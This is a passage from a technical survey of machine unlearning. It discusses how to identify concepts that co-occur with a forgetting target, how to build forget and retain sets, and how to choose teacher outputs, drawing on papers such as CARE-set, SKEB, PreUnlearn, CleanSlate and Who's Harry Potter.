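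Removing a token that resembles the target leaves the rest of the cluster farther from the target, which makes the left side large. Kim and colleagues set $\alpha=0.01$, so a token fails if removing it puts the left side at least 1% above the average for the other tokens. Suppose that average is 0.600, so the limit is 0.606. If the left side is 0.620 without "stripped" and 0.590 without "person", the procedure prunes "stripped" and keeps "person".

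The output is a list of 40 to 70 words on average, and steps 2 to 5 take under two minutes. For nudity the list includes "person", "woman", "figure" and "limb". For Van Gogh it includes "stars", "moonlight" and "mountains", and for the tench "freshwater", "fins" and "bait".

The refinement in steps 4 and 5 mainly improves forgetting. Kim and colleagues trained one model to preserve the refined list and another to preserve all 100 candidates, then attacked both with a learned input designed to make them generate nudity again. The attack succeeded for 11% of images with the refined list and 27% with the unrefined one. This makes sense, since training a model to preserve a list that contains "naked" preserves part of what it should forget. Preservation of *person*, measured by the CARE score, fell only from 0.94 to 0.88. Other settings for the number of clusters, the tokens per image and the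 pruning strictness gave attack success rates between 13% and 15%. The published settings have the lowest rate in every comparison, so the reported results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

The nudity example is a weak test of whether the procedure can discover co-occurring concepts, because the prompt in step 1 already mentions a person. Stars and fresh water are better evidence, because the prompts for Van Gogh and the tench don't mention them.

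The list also mixes concepts that co-occur with the target and ones that only look like it. The tench list contains other fish: "perch", "pike" and "walleye". They are unlikely to be in most photographs of a tench, but CLIP gives them high scores because they look like one. A developer may still want to protect them, but can't assume that every word on the list co-occurs with the target.

Distance from the target's name is also only a rough guide to harm. Step 5 removes "body", even though the word also applies to clothed people, but keeps "mistress" and "venus". The list does not rank its words by risk either. For example, after unlearning with AdvUnlearn, the CARE score was 0.87 for "lady" but 0.20 for "human".

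A developer who can read the generator's internal activations can estimate the size of the risk. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* starts with ten concepts that might be related to the target and three unrelated controls. It collects activations from one layer for prompts about each concept and keeps as neighbours the candidates whose average activation is close to the target's. The overlap is the share of the target's activations that are closer to some neighbour's activation than the median distance between the target's own activations. This overlap was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". After erasure with STEREO, the preservation score for the neighbours was 1.8 for "dog" and 32 for "castle", while a gentler method averaged 85 across five targets.

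This overlap measures shared representation, not co-occurrence. It also includes concepts that should be forgotten along with the target. For "horse", the total overlap is 0.81, and "mare" alone accounts for 0.78. A model that has properly forgotten horses should not draw a mare either. The estimate also doesn't carry over from one image generator to another. Nine of ten concepts were in overlapping regions in the CLIP text encoder of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, but none of five had measurable overlap in the text encoder of FLUX.

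### Text: entities that share a passage

In text, a developer can count directly how often two things appear together. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2026) presents a framework called SKEB that uses these counts to build a *co-mention graph* from the source text on a subject. The graph links entities (people, places, objects and events) that appear together, and gives a link more weight the more often they do. The seven Harry Potter books, counted by chapter, gave a graph of 1,296 entities and 35,922 links. Wikipedia articles on US senators from 2000 to 2010 gave 1,550 entities and 53,835 links.

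Shah and colleagues use the graph to study the forgotten knowledge itself, but a developer could also look up the target in it to find its neighbours. A chapter is a large unit for counting co-occurrence. The average entity in the Harry Potter graph has about 55 neighbours, and many of those links must mean little. Counting by sentence would probably work better, because Wu and colleagues found that unlearning is more selective when the model learned its facts from separate sentences, even within one text.

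The weight of a link can also mislead. Suppose a developer wants to remove a minor character who appears in 20 of 200 chapters. The hero appears in 198 chapters, including all 20 of those, while a spell appears in 10 chapters, 9 of them with the minor character. The hero has the heavier link, 20 against 9, but 178 chapters mention the hero without the minor character and can supply a retain set. Only one chapter mentions the spell without the minor character, so the spell is much harder to protect. A useful list therefore needs to show how many passages mention each neighbour with the target and how many mention it without the target.

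What Shah and colleagues tested is whether a question's place in the graph predicts the model's answer. Their main score for a prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{DWIS}(x,R)=\sum_{n\in N_x}\mathrm{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\mathrm{hops}(n,R)}$$

Here $N_x$ is the set of entities in the prompt, $\mathrm{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt names entity $n$, and $\mathrm{hops}(n,R)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest member of $R$, a set of central figures. A prompt that names one central figure and one entity a single link away scores $1+0.85=1.85$. Naming another entity two links away adds 0.72. The formula doesn't include link weights, so the score reflects how many names close to central figures a prompt contains more than how strongly they co-occur.

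The experiment covered both subjects and four language models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Each subject had 300 questions, which GPT-4 also rewrote in emotional, logical and authoritative styles. The researchers compared the original models with versions unlearned with one of two methods. The Who's Harry Potter method (WHP) trains a model to give generic continuations instead of specific ones. The other, GA+KL, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the retain set.

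Before unlearning, the models recalled more facts for prompts with higher scores, with correlations of +0.39 to +0.51. WHP lowered the correlations to between +0.16 and +0.33. After GA+KL, they were negative for both subjects and all four models, between −0.14 and −0.25.

Shah and colleagues attribute the original correlation to the number of routes to a well-connected fact. WHP changes the answer but leaves those routes mostly intact, so the correlation shrinks without changing sign. For GA+KL, they argue that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set. Gradient ascent on each of those facts disturbs the shared parameters again, so the damage is concentrated in the facts whose connections previously helped recall.

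This fits the previous section's account of shared parameters, but the correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in recall. Shah and colleagues also tried to show causation by rewriting prompts to name more or fewer entities. Adding names to low-scoring prompts raised recall from 11% to 69% after WHP and lowered it from 13% to 4% after GA+KL. Removing names from high-scoring prompts lowered recall from 74% to 12% after WHP and raised it from 37% to 62% after GA+KL.

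The directions of change match the correlations, but the rewrites changed more than the score. One replaced "the bill" with the 2003 Medicare act and added three senators, which gives the model facts it can repeat. That might inflate the rise after WHP, but it wouldn't explain the fall after GA+KL. The starting values are also odd. Before any rewriting, GA+KL models recalled 13% for low-scoring prompts and 37% for high-scoring ones, the reverse of what you would expect from a negative correlation.

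The researchers also trained a predictor of recall to run before unlearning. Its best AUC on held-out questions was 0.834, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen recalled prompt above a randomly chosen unrecalled one 83.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Besides the graph, the predictor uses the unlearning method, the model's size, the subject and the style of the prompt. Its data also include the original models, which recall much more, so part of its success comes from distinguishing them from the unlearned models. Three other graph measures, each correlated with the main score at 0.97 or higher, had an AUC of only about 0.51 when used alone. When Shah and colleagues trained a simpler version on one subject and tested it on the other, its AUC was 0.69 in one direction and 0.65 in the other.

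The bigger problem for a developer worried about harmless concepts is that the predictor forecasts only whether the model will still recall facts it was supposed to forget. If the explanation for GA+KL is right, the model's recall of harmless facts that share parameters with the forget set should also get worse, but the experiment doesn't test this. The graph is a sensible way to list harmless concepts that may be at risk, but there is no evidence yet on how well it predicts their loss.

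### Auditing a forget set

Su, Shah and Le (2026) ask in *PreUnlearn* whether, before unlearning, a developer can predict the collateral damage that a given forget set will cause to a given body of other text.

To get data for the predictions, they first divided Wikipedia passages into ten clusters by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster, 100 sets in all. They unlearned each set separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three algorithms: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions after the scores of the unwanted tokens have been lowered. They then measured each unlearned model's *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse, on the forget set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other clusters.

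The damage was largest on the forget set, smaller in the same cluster and smallest elsewhere. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.97 on the forget sets, 3.49 on the same domain and 2.31 on distant domains. This agrees with the findings of *What Should LLMs Forget* and of Dolgova and Stich.

Su and colleagues define a *damage ratio* that compares the harm to an evaluation set $e$ with the forgetting achieved on the forget set $f$:

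$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\big)}{\log\big(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\big)}$$

The logarithm of a perplexity is the average prediction loss per token, so each logarithm here is a rise in that loss. A ratio of 0 means that the evaluation set suffered no harm, and a ratio of 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set. For the figures above,

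$$\rho_{\text{same domain}}\approx\frac{\log 3.49}{\log 4.97}\approx0.78,\qquad \rho_{\text{distant}}\approx\frac{\log 2.31}{\log 4.97}\approx0.52$$

So passages on unrelated subjects lost about half as much as the passages the developer wanted to remove. This calculation uses averages over all the runs, while Su and colleagues compute the ratio for each pair of sets, and the average of those ratios could differ. Elsewhere in the paper, they give slightly different averages for the same runs (5.20, 3.80 and 2.42), which would make the ratios 0.81 and 0.54.

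Multiple-choice questions on the same passages showed less damage. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, 3.6 on harmless passages from the same domain and 2.9 on those from distant domains. By this measure, the harmless passages lost about a third as much accuracy as the forget sets, and it made little difference whether they came from the same domain or a distant one.

The ratio can also look alarming when the model has barely changed. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forget sets by only 5% to 65%. If perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 3% on some other text, the ratio is 0.61, even though the model has forgotten very little and its performance on the other text is almost the same. A developer should look at the two perplexity changes as well as their ratio.

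The predictor, which Su and colleagues call an auditor, takes a forget set and an evaluation set and estimates the damage ratio. It computes 80 features, including text length, vocabulary variety, how widely each set spreads in meaning, and the distance between the averages of the two sets. The measures of meaning use vectors from a separate sentence-embedding model. The researchers trained three kinds of regression model on nine of the clusters, leaving out one at a time for testing, then tested them on the tenth. The table gives the share of variation in the damage ratio that the predictions explained ($R^2$), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

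| Model and algorithm | Best score, leaving out one of nine clusters | Scores on the tenth cluster, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.61 to 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.26 to 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

These scores are good for a prediction made without unlearning anything, but they depend heavily on the choice of regression model. For Qwen with gradient ascent, the simplest regression model scored 0.75 on the tenth cluster and the most elaborate scored 0.26, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to trust. The paper's figures for how well the auditor *ranks* risks also conflict. For Llama with UNDIAL, the rank correlation is 0.59 in one table but 0.86 or higher in the text, under the same test.

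The auditor must be trained on many finished unlearning runs, 100 for each combination of model and algorithm in this study. A developer with one forget set and no earlier runs can still use the distance between the average vectors. On Llama, predictors that used only this kind of information had rank correlations of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL, compared with 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59 for the full auditor.

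All of this measures how close texts are in meaning, not whether concepts occur together. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget how nerve agents work, and the forget set includes many news reports on the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury that mention the city's cathedral. An article on the cathedral's medieval spire is far from nerve agents in meaning, so the auditor would probably rate it as safe. It would rate an article on pesticides as risky even if no forget document mentioned them. The results also don't show how much of the damage came from resemblance and how much from shared passages, because texts on one subject tend to have both.

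The auditor also needs a source of evaluation sets. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) generates candidates from Wikipedia, which helps when the training text is unavailable. A language model names the topic behind each question in a forget benchmark, and a search tool returns the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic in meaning. The language model then writes multiple-choice questions from those articles. Applied to WMDP's biology questions, this method produced 352,961 questions around 584 topics. All eight unlearning methods tested reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered as topics became more distant.

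The neighbours vary in how closely they relate to the target. For the 2001 anthrax attacks, the first few articles cover anthrax weapons, a suspect in the case and the bacterium. For Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, the nearest article is about an album of the same name, and the seventh is about the colour orange. Rinberg and colleagues warn that unlearning may suppress knowledge of two researchers together because their names often appear in the same texts, even if their work is unrelated. Their search could miss such a pair because it compares articles by meaning.

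### Matching the method to the available data and model

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can get hold of.

| Available to the developer | Method | What it gives | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An image generator that still draws the target | CARE-set, from Kim and colleagues | A list of words to protect | Phrases of several words, and harmless words close to the target's name |
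| The generator's activations and some candidate concepts | Overlap, from *You Can't Have It Both Ways* | An estimate of how much the target shares with its neighbours | Concepts that nobody proposed |
| The training text or a close substitute | Co-mention graph, from Shah and colleagues | Entities that share passages with the target | Harmless concepts that look similar but never appear with the target |
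| Only the target's topic | Wikipedia search, from Rinberg and colleagues | Articles ranked by closeness in meaning | Concepts that share passages with the target but belong to another subject |
| Many finished unlearning runs on the same model | Auditor, from Su and colleagues | Predicted damage to each evaluation set | Damage from co-occurrence between texts that are far apart in meaning |

Kim and colleagues have released code that builds the CARE-set with two commands, one to generate the images and one to produce the list. It is the obvious starting point when the model is an image generator. The developer still has to read the list, because the procedure can wrongly keep or drop words.

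People who apply unlearning to an openly released language model usually don't have its training text, so they can't build a full co-mention graph. They can still count the names and subjects in the forget set. The count will miss associations the model learned from other documents, but it covers the text the forget loss will act on. In the Salisbury example, the count would put the cathedral on the list of concepts at risk, and a search by meaning would add pesticides.

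## Choosing the examples to forget and to retain

Once a developer has a list of concepts at risk, they choose which examples to put in the forget set and which in the retain set.

### Documents, passages or single facts

A developer can put whole documents into the forget set, only the relevant passages, or sentences that each state one fact. Take this invented biography:

> (1) Ines Varga grew up in Szeged. (2) She taught geography at Harbour School in Hull for thirty years. (3) In 2009 her doctors told her that she had epilepsy. (4) She gave up her driving licence the same month. (5) Harbour School opened in 1887 and runs its own weather station.

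| Sentence | If the target is her illness | If the target is everything about her |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Szeged | Surrounds the target | Carries the target |
| 2. Teaching at Harbour School | Surrounds the target | Carries the target, but also names the school |
| 3. Epilepsy | Carries the target | Carries the target |
| 4. Driving licence | Gives a clue to the target | Carries the target |
| 5. The school's history | Surrounds the target | Surrounds the target |

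Suppose Varga wants the model to forget her illness. Only sentence 3 of the biography states it, so putting the whole biography in the forget set would also train the model to forget Szeged, geography lessons and the school's weather station.

Sentence 4 is a harder case. It doesn't mention epilepsy, but people with epilepsy often have to stop driving, so it makes the illness easier to guess. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) compared forget sets that include supporting facts with sets of the same size that don't. On the language model Qwen3.5-27B, with 236 forget examples, including supporting facts raised the forgetting score by 0.033 to 0.167 and lowered the score for nearby knowledge by 0.033 to 0.112 across all five unlearning methods. A developer should therefore add sentences like the fourth only when the request requires that nobody be able to infer the fact.

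*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) distinguishes unlearning specific facts about a person from unlearning everything about them. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* finds that success at the larger task depends heavily on the size of the forget set and on how much of the model's knowledge about the person the set covers. The dataset in *Opt-Out* (2024) has 15,651 forget examples for 20 well-known people, or nearly 800 each. With that many examples, some will almost certainly mention employers, home towns and colleagues, so cutting documents into smaller pieces can't keep every co-occurring concept out of the forget set.

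The text to forget can also be smaller than a sentence. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) unlearn only some of the tokens in each passage. They report that this preserves retained knowledge well in tests of six unlearning algorithms on two benchmarks. This could help with sentence 2, which mentions both Varga's job and the school. But when models had learned facts from biographies, Wu and colleagues got more selective unlearning by using the whole biography as the forget text, so smaller pieces aren't always better.

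### From a request to a forget set

Often the developer has no document to start from. For example, a songwriter may ask that a model stop reproducing a song, and the developer must then find the relevant text. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built CleanSlate, a benchmark for this step, from 4,616 songs in the American charts and 50 books. After unlearning, the model should no longer reproduce the requested works word for word, but it should still answer questions about them and reproduce the other works as before.

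Finding the text to forget is hard because lyrics are scattered across many documents. In one training corpus, matches of at least five words cover 94.2% of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and come from at least 147 documents. The lyrics also appear in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A developer who put these whole documents into the forget set would also train the model against unrelated text, such as the rest of the sandwich review.

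To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues cut each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. They call a window extractable if the model, given the first 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the next 100. A request normally covered 50 works that the model could partly reproduce. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the forget set:

- Two used BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, on different collections of text.
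- One searched for exact matches with the requested works and took the text around them.
- *Evaluation-aware selection* took every window of the requested works, including those used in the test. Jha and colleagues treat it as a check on the evaluation, since it relies on knowing the test.

They ran unlearning on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't need a frozen reference model. The table gives averages over the six.

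| Selection | Fall in extractable windows, requested works | Fall in extractable windows, other works | Change in accuracy on questions about the works | Average change on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining text | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 points | −0.5 points |
| BM25, later training text | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Exact matches, later training text | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 points | −0.4 points |
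| Evaluation-aware | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 points | −5.5 points |

The three searches suppressed about a fifth of the requested text and slightly more of the other text. For Llama-3.1-8B, they removed 17% to 29% of the extractable windows in the requested works and 51% to 56% in the others. Evaluation-aware selection removed nearly all the requested text, but also most of the other text. It lowered Llama's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, by 37.6 points.

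The weak suppression depends on the unlearning method as well as the searches. Jha and colleagues reused the same forget sets with UNDIAL on three of the models. With BM25 on pretraining text, the fall in the requested works was 98.2%, compared with 10.5% under SimNPO on the same models. But the fall in other works was also much larger, at 83.5% compared with 18.7%. No combination of selection and unlearning method removed the requested works while leaving most of the others intact.

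Some of these differences probably reflect the amount of training. UNDIAL ran for two passes over the forget set and SimNPO for one. For OLMo-3-32B, the evaluation-aware forget set was also much larger, with 67,323 windows compared with 2,737 in the smallest search-based set, so the model took about 25 times as many training steps to unlearn the requested works with the evaluation-aware set. A fair test of selection would give every method the same number of windows and steps.

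The retain set may matter even more. Every run used the same 1,646 rows of Wikipedia text, which probably contain few lyrics and little fiction. If so, very little in the training protected the other songs and books. Jha and colleagues kept the retain set fixed to isolate the effect of the forget set, so their results don't show whether a retain set of other songs would have prevented the damage.

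### Four kinds of retain example

Developers commonly choose retain examples in one of four ways. In the illustrations below, mostly from Chang and Lee's work on retain sets, the model must forget the novelist J. K. Rowling.

| Kind | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Any Wikipedia paragraph | Sample from a general collection |
| Same-domain neighbour | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? | Choose people in the same profession |
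| Linked entity | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? | Choose people whose Wikipedia pages link to the target's page and back |
| Similar syntax | When was Nelson Mandela born? | Reuse the wording of the forget questions |

Random text is the easiest to collect, but adding more of it may not help much. *RA$^2$* (2026) cut a retain set of 500 Wikipedia examples to as few as 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 56.6% with 500 examples and 56.0% with 25, and it didn't fall steadily in between. Scores on subjects near the target varied, and some rose with smaller sets. The unlearning method tested also protects nearby knowledge by other means, so the result may not apply to simpler methods.

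*Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (Chang and Lee, 2025) compared the other three kinds. One experiment made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget ten prominent people, and the other made Llama-2-7B-Chat forget 1% of TOFU's invented authors, where linked entities don't apply. Chang and Lee used gradient ascent, NPO, training the model to answer "I don't know", and direct preference optimization, which trains it to prefer a refusal to the original answer. Because stronger forgetting usually does more damage, they tuned every method to a similar level of forgetting.

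To find questions with similar syntax, they replaced names and dates with placeholders and compared the resulting sentences $s_1'$ and $s_2'$:

$$\text{similarity}=1-\frac{d(s_1',s_2')}{\max(\text{len}(s_1'),\text{len}(s_2'))}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sentence into the other. "When was X born?" becomes "Where was X born?" in two edits, and the longer sentence has 17 characters, so their similarity is $1-2/17\approx0.88$. "When did X die?" is seven edits away from the first question, so their similarity is only 0.56. For the real people, Chang and Lee grouped the forget questions by this measure, kept groups of at least three, and filled the templates with names from outside the other sets. The model had to answer each question correctly before unlearning.

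Answers were scored before and after unlearning on wording, meaning, probability and factual correctness, and the groups of questions were compared by the percentage fall in their average score. Among the single groups, scores fell most for questions with similar syntax in both experiments. They fell about equally for same-domain neighbours and linked entities. Scores fell further for questions that combined similar syntax with a shared domain or a link to the target than for any single group.

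The linked entities are the closest match to co-occurring concepts, because their Wikipedia pages and the target's page mention each other. Yet they did no worse than people who only shared the target's profession. This suggests that appearing together in the original training text may matter less than what the forget examples contain. But the linked entities were all people, and the experiment didn't vary how often they appeared with the target, so it is weak evidence about places, employers or everyday objects.

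It is also unclear whether syntax itself causes the damage, because two questions of the form "When was X born?" have similar wording and ask for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, those from the similar-syntax group still lost more than the others. If shared wording were the whole cause, paraphrasing should have removed most of the difference, so the kind of fact probably matters too.

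*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives some evidence that wording plays a role. It separates answers into words that recur across many answers and keywords that carry the forgotten information, and finds that unlearning suppresses the recurring words more. *What Should LLMs Forget* found larger changes on the words that carry the fact, but it used a different measure and methods based on reinforcement learning, so the pattern may depend on the method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses GPT-4o to rewrite the forget questions in varied forms, to stop forgotten facts from coming back when someone later trains the model on similarly worded text. Varied wording might also reduce the harm to any one form of question, though this is an inference.

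Chang and Lee then tried each kind of neighbour as the retain set. Training on similar-syntax questions preserved that group best. The advantage over the other retain sets averaged 14.7 percentage points when the retain loss was the ordinary training loss, and 7.35 points when it penalised changes in the model's output probabilities. On the other two groups, this retain set often did about as well as a set made from the group itself, or better. The comparison didn't include random text.

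### Selecting and weighting retain examples automatically

Some automatic methods look for retain examples as *unlike* the target as possible. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, criticise this approach because a dissimilar example isn't necessarily informative about what the model should keep. Their method starts from 10 or 20 examples of the unwanted behaviour and computes the average gradient $g_f$, the direction in parameter space associated with that behaviour. It removes this direction from the gradient $g_x$ of every possible retain example:

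$$g_x^{\perp}=g_x-\frac{g_x\cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\,g_f$$

It then groups the remaining gradients into clusters and picks representative examples from each, so one common type of text can't dominate. Bushipaka and colleagues report that this improves general performance at a comparable level of forgetting, across two subjects, two model families and four unlearning methods.

The method has a drawback for co-occurring concepts because, before choosing retain examples, it sets aside a pool of the examples whose gradients are closest to the target's. In the Harry Potter experiment, this pool had 400 examples, but only 100 examples in the whole collection were about Harry Potter. At least 300 harmless examples, the ones most similar to the target by this measure, were therefore excluded from the retain set. A developer who uses the method should check the pool by hand and return the harmless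 examples to the candidates for the retain set.

*Adaptive neighbourhood sampling*, from *What Should LLMs Forget*, gives such examples more weight. It ranks the retain examples by their distance from the forget set in the model's representations, with the closest first, and assigns each example $x'$ a weight:

$$w(x')=1+\beta\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}(x')}{\lceil\alpha|D_r|\rceil}\right)$$

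Training draws examples in proportion to their weights. The fraction $\alpha$ sets how many examples get extra weight, and $\beta$ sets how much they get. For example, with 1,000 retain examples, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=2$, the closest example has a weight of 2.99, the hundredth has 2, and all from the two-hundredth onwards have 1. The closest 200 examples make up a third of the retain examples drawn, instead of a fifth.

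The distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an example is from the centre of the forget set relative to how much the forget examples vary in that direction. The developer needs to compute it only once. On part of RWKU, the ranking barely changed during training, with a rank correlation of 0.998.

In the experiments, this sampling was added to a reinforcement-learning method that already had two other new components. The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The retain score measures how well the model answers questions about the target's neighbours in RWKU.

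| Version | Retain score, PPO | Retain score, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before unlearning | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| Existing unlearning method | 61.4 | 71.9 |
| With the two other components | 61.6 | 65.3 |
| With adaptive neighbourhood sampling as well | 67.7 | 71.1 |

The sampling raised the retain score by about 6 points in both cases and changed forgetting by half a point or less. But under GRPO, this gain only made up for the drop caused by the other components, and the final score was slightly below the existing method's. The experiment also doesn't show how much the sampling would help by itself.

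Ranking by distance from a single centre can fail when the forget set is mixed. In the Salisbury example, the centre might lie between the chemistry texts and the news reports, far from an article on the cathedral. Dolgova and Stich suggest finding the nearest retained examples for each forget example separately, or dividing the forget set into groups and using the centre of each. Searching separately for each example takes more computation, but approximate search can reduce this.

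Protecting near neighbours can also interfere with forgetting. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* describes a method for image classifiers that first protects only the classes far from the target. When the researchers also protected near neighbours at this stage, accuracy on the forget set rose to 7.13% on training images and 5.00% on test images. Both figures are still low, so the interference was modest, but a developer who adds near neighbours should check forgetting again.

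### A rule for building the retain set

For every concept at risk, the retain set should include examples that show the concept without the target, and some of them should have the same form as the forget examples. Where possible, it should also include the target's name in harmless contexts. If the model must forget Ines Varga's epilepsy, a retain set could contain the following:

| Part of the rule | Example | Evidence |
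|---|---|---|
| The co-occurring concept without the target | Harbour School opened in 1887. | Tested in image generators; mostly inference for text |
| The same form as the forget examples | Which illness did doctors diagnose in Stephen Hawking? | Tested by Chang and Lee on questions about people and other entities |
| The target's name in a harmless context | Ines Varga bought three tickets at £12 each. How much did she pay? | Inference |
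| Several kinds of neighbour together | Other teachers, other schools in Hull, general facts about epilepsy | Tested in earlier work cited by Bushipaka and colleagues |
| More weight for the examples nearest the target | Draw facts about epilepsy more often than random text | Tested only in combination with other changes |

The evidence from image generators is Kim and colleagues' result with "figure" as the only retained word. For text, a direct test would be to unlearn the same target with and without passages on a co-occurring concept, then compare what the model still knows about that concept. Chang and Lee's experiment comes close to this test but uses linked people instead of measured co-occurrence.

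When a concept rarely appears without the target, the developer can write new examples of it, but must check that none of them contains clues to the target. "Varga stopped driving in 2009" would be a poor retain example, because it teaches the model a clue to her illness. For the same reason, removing the target's name from a passage isn't enough to make it safe to retain.

Including the target's name in harmless retain examples is recommended because, if the name appears only in forget examples, the model can satisfy both losses by failing whenever the name appears. The retain examples penalise that shortcut, but they may not remove it completely. In the three-weight model, adding the third concept to the retain set, both alone and with the target, only reduces the target's unwanted negative weight from −1 to −½, because the forget example still trains the model towards the wrong output.

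## Choosing what the model should produce instead

Besides choosing the examples, the developer has to decide what the model should produce on the forget set. The options below are for the word "epilepsy" in the invented sentence "In 2009 Ines Varga's doctors told her that she had epilepsy".

| Choice | Effect of training at "epilepsy" | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Push the output away from the truth | Lowers the word's probability without specifying a replacement | Gradient ascent, NPO |
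| Push it towards noise or a refusal | Disturbs the model's internal state, or teaches it to answer "I don't know" | RMU, refusal training |
| Train towards the output of a model ignorant only of the target | Spreads the probability over illnesses that any teacher might have | Who's Harry Potter and its successors |

A model without information about Varga's illness would still give "epilepsy" some probability, perhaps 2%, because some people have it. Driving the probability to zero goes too far, because the model then behaves as if it had information that she did *not* have epilepsy. The model without the information would also still complete "Harbour School in" with "Hull". Its output therefore shows what to keep as well as what to remove, like the target of 1 instead of 0 in the three-weight model. But the developer doesn't have this model and has to approximate it.

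### Imitating a model that never knew the target

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich's Who's Harry Potter method (2023) approximates the ignorant model by changing names. The developer replaces "Harry Potter" in a text with a generic name such as "Jon" and records what the original model predicts. The developer then trains the model to make the same predictions for the text with the real name. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a causal explanation of why this works and uses that explanation to improve the method.

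Their example is the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. The input $X$ is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in 1819 in the town of", the output $Y$ is "Rantzau", and $E$ is the set of facts about Wattenbach that the model should forget. The causal graph has three arrows:

- $E$ to $X$: the writer mentioned 1819 because of the facts about Wattenbach.
- $E$ to $Y$: the facts about Wattenbach determine which town comes next.
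- $X$ to $Y$: the words "in the town of" call for the name of a town, whoever the sentence is about.

The facts in $E$ are a *confounder*, a common cause of the input and the output. A model without those facts would rely only on the direct path from $X$ to $Y$, so unlearning becomes a matter of recovering that path. The standard way to do this is to imagine worlds in which Wattenbach had a different life and average over them:

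$$p(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_e p(Y\mid X=x,E=e)\,p(E=e)$$

The notation $do(X=x)$ means that someone sets the input by hand, so its wording gives no clue about which of these worlds is the real one. The original model supplies only one term of the sum, because its training text came from the real world. Liu and colleagues estimate other terms by borrowing the lives of other people:

1. Replace Wattenbach's name in the text with another name, such as Paul Marston.
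2. Instruct the original model to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record its probabilities for the next token.
3. Move any probability on Marston's name back to Wattenbach's name.
4. Repeat with other names, 20 in the main experiments on real people, and average the probabilities.

The result is the *teacher distribution*. The researchers then train a copy of the model to match it at every position in the document.

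The method protects co-occurring concepts by leaving the other names in the text unchanged. If the document says that Rantzau is in Holstein, changing Wattenbach's name should hardly affect the prediction of "Holstein", so training has little to change there. The words "German historian" also stay, so the teacher may still favour German birthplaces, as a reader who had never heard of Wattenbach would.

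Averaging also makes the model more likely to say it doesn't know. Suppose that for each of the 20 names, the model gives a different town a probability of 60% and an answer such as "I don't know" a probability of 10%. After averaging, each town has a probability of only 3%, while "I don't know" still has 10% and becomes the most likely answer. Liu and colleagues found that the model made up fewer answers as they averaged over more names. With their full method, the model answered over 90% of questions about the forgotten people by indicating that the information was unavailable, although another comparison in the paper gives 84%.

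Step 3 prevents sudden changes of subject. In a test without it, the researchers used Donald Trump as the replacement for the actress Dany Robin. When they asked the trained model for Robin's birth name, it answered that Donald Trump's birth name was Donald John Trump.

The first of the causal argument's two assumptions is that the input influences the output and not the reverse. This assumption fails for "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", where the writer probably mentions Germany because the sentence is about Wattenbach. Liu and colleagues note that most Wikipedia sentences begin with the person's name, and suggest converting other documents into that style.

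The second assumption is that the model's information about other people and places stays fixed while the facts about Wattenbach vary. This can't be exactly true. If that information includes where a man's brothers grew up, some childhoods are much more likely for him than others. Liu and colleagues ignore this and give every replacement person equal weight. The approximation is probably reasonable for the obscure people they tested, all of whom had Wikipedia pages with fewer than 2,000 views a month. They excluded celebrities because information about them interacts with too many other entities to be removed without damaging the model.

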